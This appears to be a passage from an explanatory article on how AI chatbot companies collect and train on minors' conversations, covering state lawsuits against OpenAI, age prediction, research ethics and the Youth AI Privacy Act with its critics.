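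The value of the "wine" is hard to estimate. The lawyers put OpenAI's worth at over $1 trillion. If a court accepted that figure, attributed 1% of it to users' conversations, and found that minors had written 5% of those, the class would get $500 million. With five million members, the average child would receive $100, twice what Google paid parents for videos of their teenagers' faces. If the court attributed 10% of the company's value to conversations, the average would be $1,000. The percentages and the class size are invented. Nobody can reliably measure how much of the company's value comes from users' conversations, and auditors struggle to detect even one person's influence on a model.

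Paying by the token would also give the most money to the children who disclosed the most. That follows from treating conversations as property, but it fits badly with the complaint that OpenAI should never have had them. Bot Mutiny does not list deleting the conversations as a remedy. The Alexa order required Amazon to delete children's recordings but gave the families no money.

### What the states allege

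On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent, and without doing enough to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

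Montana brings its data claim under state privacy law. The states also criticise the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, calling them part of a façade of safety. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

Florida had sued in June, asking a court to stop OpenAI from collecting or using minors' data unless the company gives notice, gets a parent's consent, offers a way to opt out and limits how much it collects, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. This would let parents decide, as COPPA does for younger children. The nine states each sued in a different court, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same sign-up page.

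OpenAI disagrees with the states' allegations and has argued that lawsuits and criticism could push teenagers towards AI services with fewer protections. That might happen if a court made ChatGPT much harder for teenagers to use. The argument is weaker against the claim about data, because OpenAI could keep serving teenagers without training on what they write.

### How a company learns who is under 18

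A typed age is easy to collect but also easy to fake, and OpenAI no longer relies on it alone. In June it said that it had built "age prediction", released tools for parents and disallowed advertising aimed at children, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Age prediction software estimates whether a user is likely to be a minor and, unlike face-based age checks, can work without asking the user for anything new.

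Predicting ages protects teenagers who lied at sign-up, but it also weakens a company's defence that it did not know they were minors. If the software estimates that a self-described 19-year-old is about 15, the company has a new reason to seek a parent's permission.

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls, break reminders and alerts to parents in some cases of serious concern about self-harm. The alerts go to parents who have linked their accounts to the child's, so they would not reach a parent who never knew the child had an account, which the lawyers say can easily happen.

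Developers who recruit volunteers for a speech dataset can avoid asking parents for permission by setting a minimum age of 18. A chatbot company could do the same, but if its product is popular and people sign up for it alone, teenagers who want to use it will claim to be 18 and the company will store their conversations as those of adults.

### Studying what teenagers do with chatbots

According to survey figures cited by the senators behind a bill on chatbots and children, about two-thirds of teenagers used chatbots in 2025, roughly a quarter used them daily, and a third had chosen an AI "companion" over a person for a serious conversation.

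Surveys record only what teenagers remember and are willing to report. A chatbot company's stored conversations can show what the chatbot replied, for example to a girl who asked about her weight, but researchers have to decide how to handle users' ages before using them.

Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 accounts, and 200 belong to minors, of whom 80 gave their real age and 120 claimed to be adults. If the researcher drops everyone who declared an age under 18, to avoid having to ask their parents, 920 accounts remain and 120 of them (13%) still belong to minors. The researcher would describe the study as covering adults, but the data would include teenagers' private conversations, used without anyone's permission. Nobody could use the data to learn about teenagers, because their accounts would look like all the others.

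Researchers could instead ask teenagers to donate their conversations, with a parent's permission and their own assent. The sample would probably be biased, as ATN 113's investigators feared in an HIV trial, and would leave out some of the most important conversations to study. A teenager who has asked a chatbot about being gay, or about a violent father, is unlikely to ask a parent for permission.

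Researchers can also test a chatbot without teenagers' data by writing the messages themselves. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine investigated chatbots in November 2025 and rated the risk to teenagers who use them for emotional support "unacceptable". According to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, the chatbots handled direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when the distress was subtler or emerged over time.

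In October 2026 Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT for Teens the same rating. Arntz recounts that in the group's tests the product failed to alert parents during conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The group asked OpenAI to pause the product. OpenAI disputed the findings and said that its alerts cover limited situations and may not identify every concern.

An ethics board would be very unlikely to let researchers put 14-year-olds through a crisis to see whether an alert goes off, so testers have good reason to invent the messages. This works well for direct statements, which are easy to write, but less well for distress that a teenager hints at over several weeks, because an adult has to guess how a 14-year-old would hint. Real conversations would make a better test, but they belong to teenagers who never agreed to this use, and the companies hold them.

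### What the Youth AI Privacy Act would do

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the original House version of COPPA, introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. It would apply whenever a company that offers a chatbot knows that a user is under 18. This description is based on Markey's August draft (U.S. Senate, *Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026), which a committee later amended.

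Under the draft, a company could not use a minor's personal data to train AI, or pass the data to anyone else for that purpose. It could use what a minor types, says or uploads only to produce the chatbot's replies, or to find and reduce risks of harm to users. The limit on use covers everything a minor provides, so a company could probably not avoid it by removing the child's name. Companies also could not advertise to minors through a chatbot or build profiles of their personalities.

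Markey's draft would bar training on a child's data even if a parent agreed, much as the Declaration of Helsinki limits the research that a parent may permit. By contrast, COPPA, the Florida lawsuit and the rules for research all treat a parent's permission as a way to make the use of a child's data acceptable.

| Rule | Whose agreement it requires for a 15-year-old | Whether the company may train on the conversations |
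|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Nobody's, because it stops at 13 | Yes |
| OpenAI's terms | A parent's, but the Hawaii plaintiffs allege that nobody checks | Yes, according to the plaintiffs |
| The plaintiffs' reading of California law | A parent's, and the child's word for it is not enough | Not on the basis of terms the child accepted |
| The order Florida wants | A parent's | Only with notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and limits on collection |
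| Youth AI Privacy Act, August draft | Nobody's | No, except to find or reduce risks of harm |

By default, a chatbot could use only what the minor had said in the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent who gave verifiable consent could extend the session to as long as 30 days, but the company could not make this a condition of using the chatbot.

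The remaining rules, which concern design, would require a chatbot to tell minors at the start of each conversation that it is not human. They would also bar it from sending minors push notifications, rewarding frequent use, starting conversations or showing the typing bubbles that make it seem like a person.

Markey's main reasons are that minors are especially likely to mistake a chatbot for a person and tell it sensitive things, and that companies keep this information to personalise replies and train models. EPIC (2026) and other groups wrote to the committee in support, saying that chatbots were becoming children's always-available confidants and could collect intimate information and foster dependence. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, supported the limits on memory to stop chatbots accumulating sensitive information about children.

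The limits on memory might conflict with safety. Chatbots do worst when distress emerges gradually, and a chatbot that cannot use Monday's conversation on Friday is less likely to notice a pattern. The draft would let a company search older messages for signs of danger, and the company might be able to alert a person. But the draft seems to forbid using those messages to change the chatbot's reply, because the rule on replies does not include the exception for harm.

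The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote on 5 August. EPIC welcomed the vote but reported that members had removed parents' right to sue (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). Without that right, a parent like the one in Hawaii would have to rely on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce the act.

The committee's approval is the latest step listed in FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill still needs votes in the full Senate and the House. The House has already passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

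Without waiting for Congress, state legislators introduced nearly 126 bills about chatbots in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). One chamber of Michigan's legislature has passed a bill that restricts training and deals with age checks.

The same Senate committee also approved Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which takes the opposite approach to consent. Teenagers would need a parent's agreement to open an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. This would give parents the say that OpenAI's terms promise them. It would also shut out teenagers who want advice because a parent is the problem, or push them to claim to be adults.

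### Whether protecting minors means checking everyone

This is the bill that Daly criticised on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), because protecting only minors leads companies to check everyone's age. EFF (2026) stressed in a letter to the committee that adults would bear the consequences too. It wants Congress to give all users the same protection, so that no company needs to know anyone's age.

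EFF approves of the limits on training and profiling but thinks they should cover adults too. It is more critical of the exception for harm because the bill does not make clear what "harm to users" means. A company could try to describe almost any improvement as reducing harm, for example by arguing that a wrong answer about homework harms a pupil. But without some exception, companies could not use real conversations to find out why their chatbots miss a teenager's distress. Limiting the definition to physical danger and abuse would answer much of the criticism.

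Supporters reply that the bill does not require age checks. Under the draft, companies do not have to install an age gate or collect any information about age that they do not already collect. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, considers this a strength because federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws that required age gates.

The reply is correct about what the bill requires, but EFF's objection is about what companies would choose to do. Under the draft, a company "knows" that a user is a minor if a reasonable person in its position would have known, so a cautious company might check everyone's age. Other critics instead expect companies to claim ignorance to avoid the rules. The broad definition makes that harder than it is under COPPA, at least for a company that already predicts its users' ages.

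The objection is weaker against the ban on training than against the rules on design. In the example of 1,000 accounts, dropping the declared minors left 920 accounts, 120 of which belonged to undeclared minors. Suppose the company also runs software that catches 90% of those minors and wrongly flags 10% of the 800 adults. Excluding every flagged account from training removes 108 minors and 80 adults. Of the 732 accounts left, 12 (1.6%) belong to minors. The chatbot still works as before for the 80 adults, and nobody has had to show an identity document.

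The bill's design rules on memory and notifications could lead to the collection of passports and face scans that EFF fears. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager would find that the chatbot forgot last week's conversation, and would want to prove their age to get it back. Congress could avoid most of that problem by passing the training ban without the design rules.

EFF's proposal would also run into difficulty if it required companies to get each user's agreement before training on their conversations. Teenagers could click "agree" too, and a company would again have to know who was under 18 to tell whose agreement counted. Banning all training on users' conversations would avoid this problem, but it would also stop willing adults from contributing.
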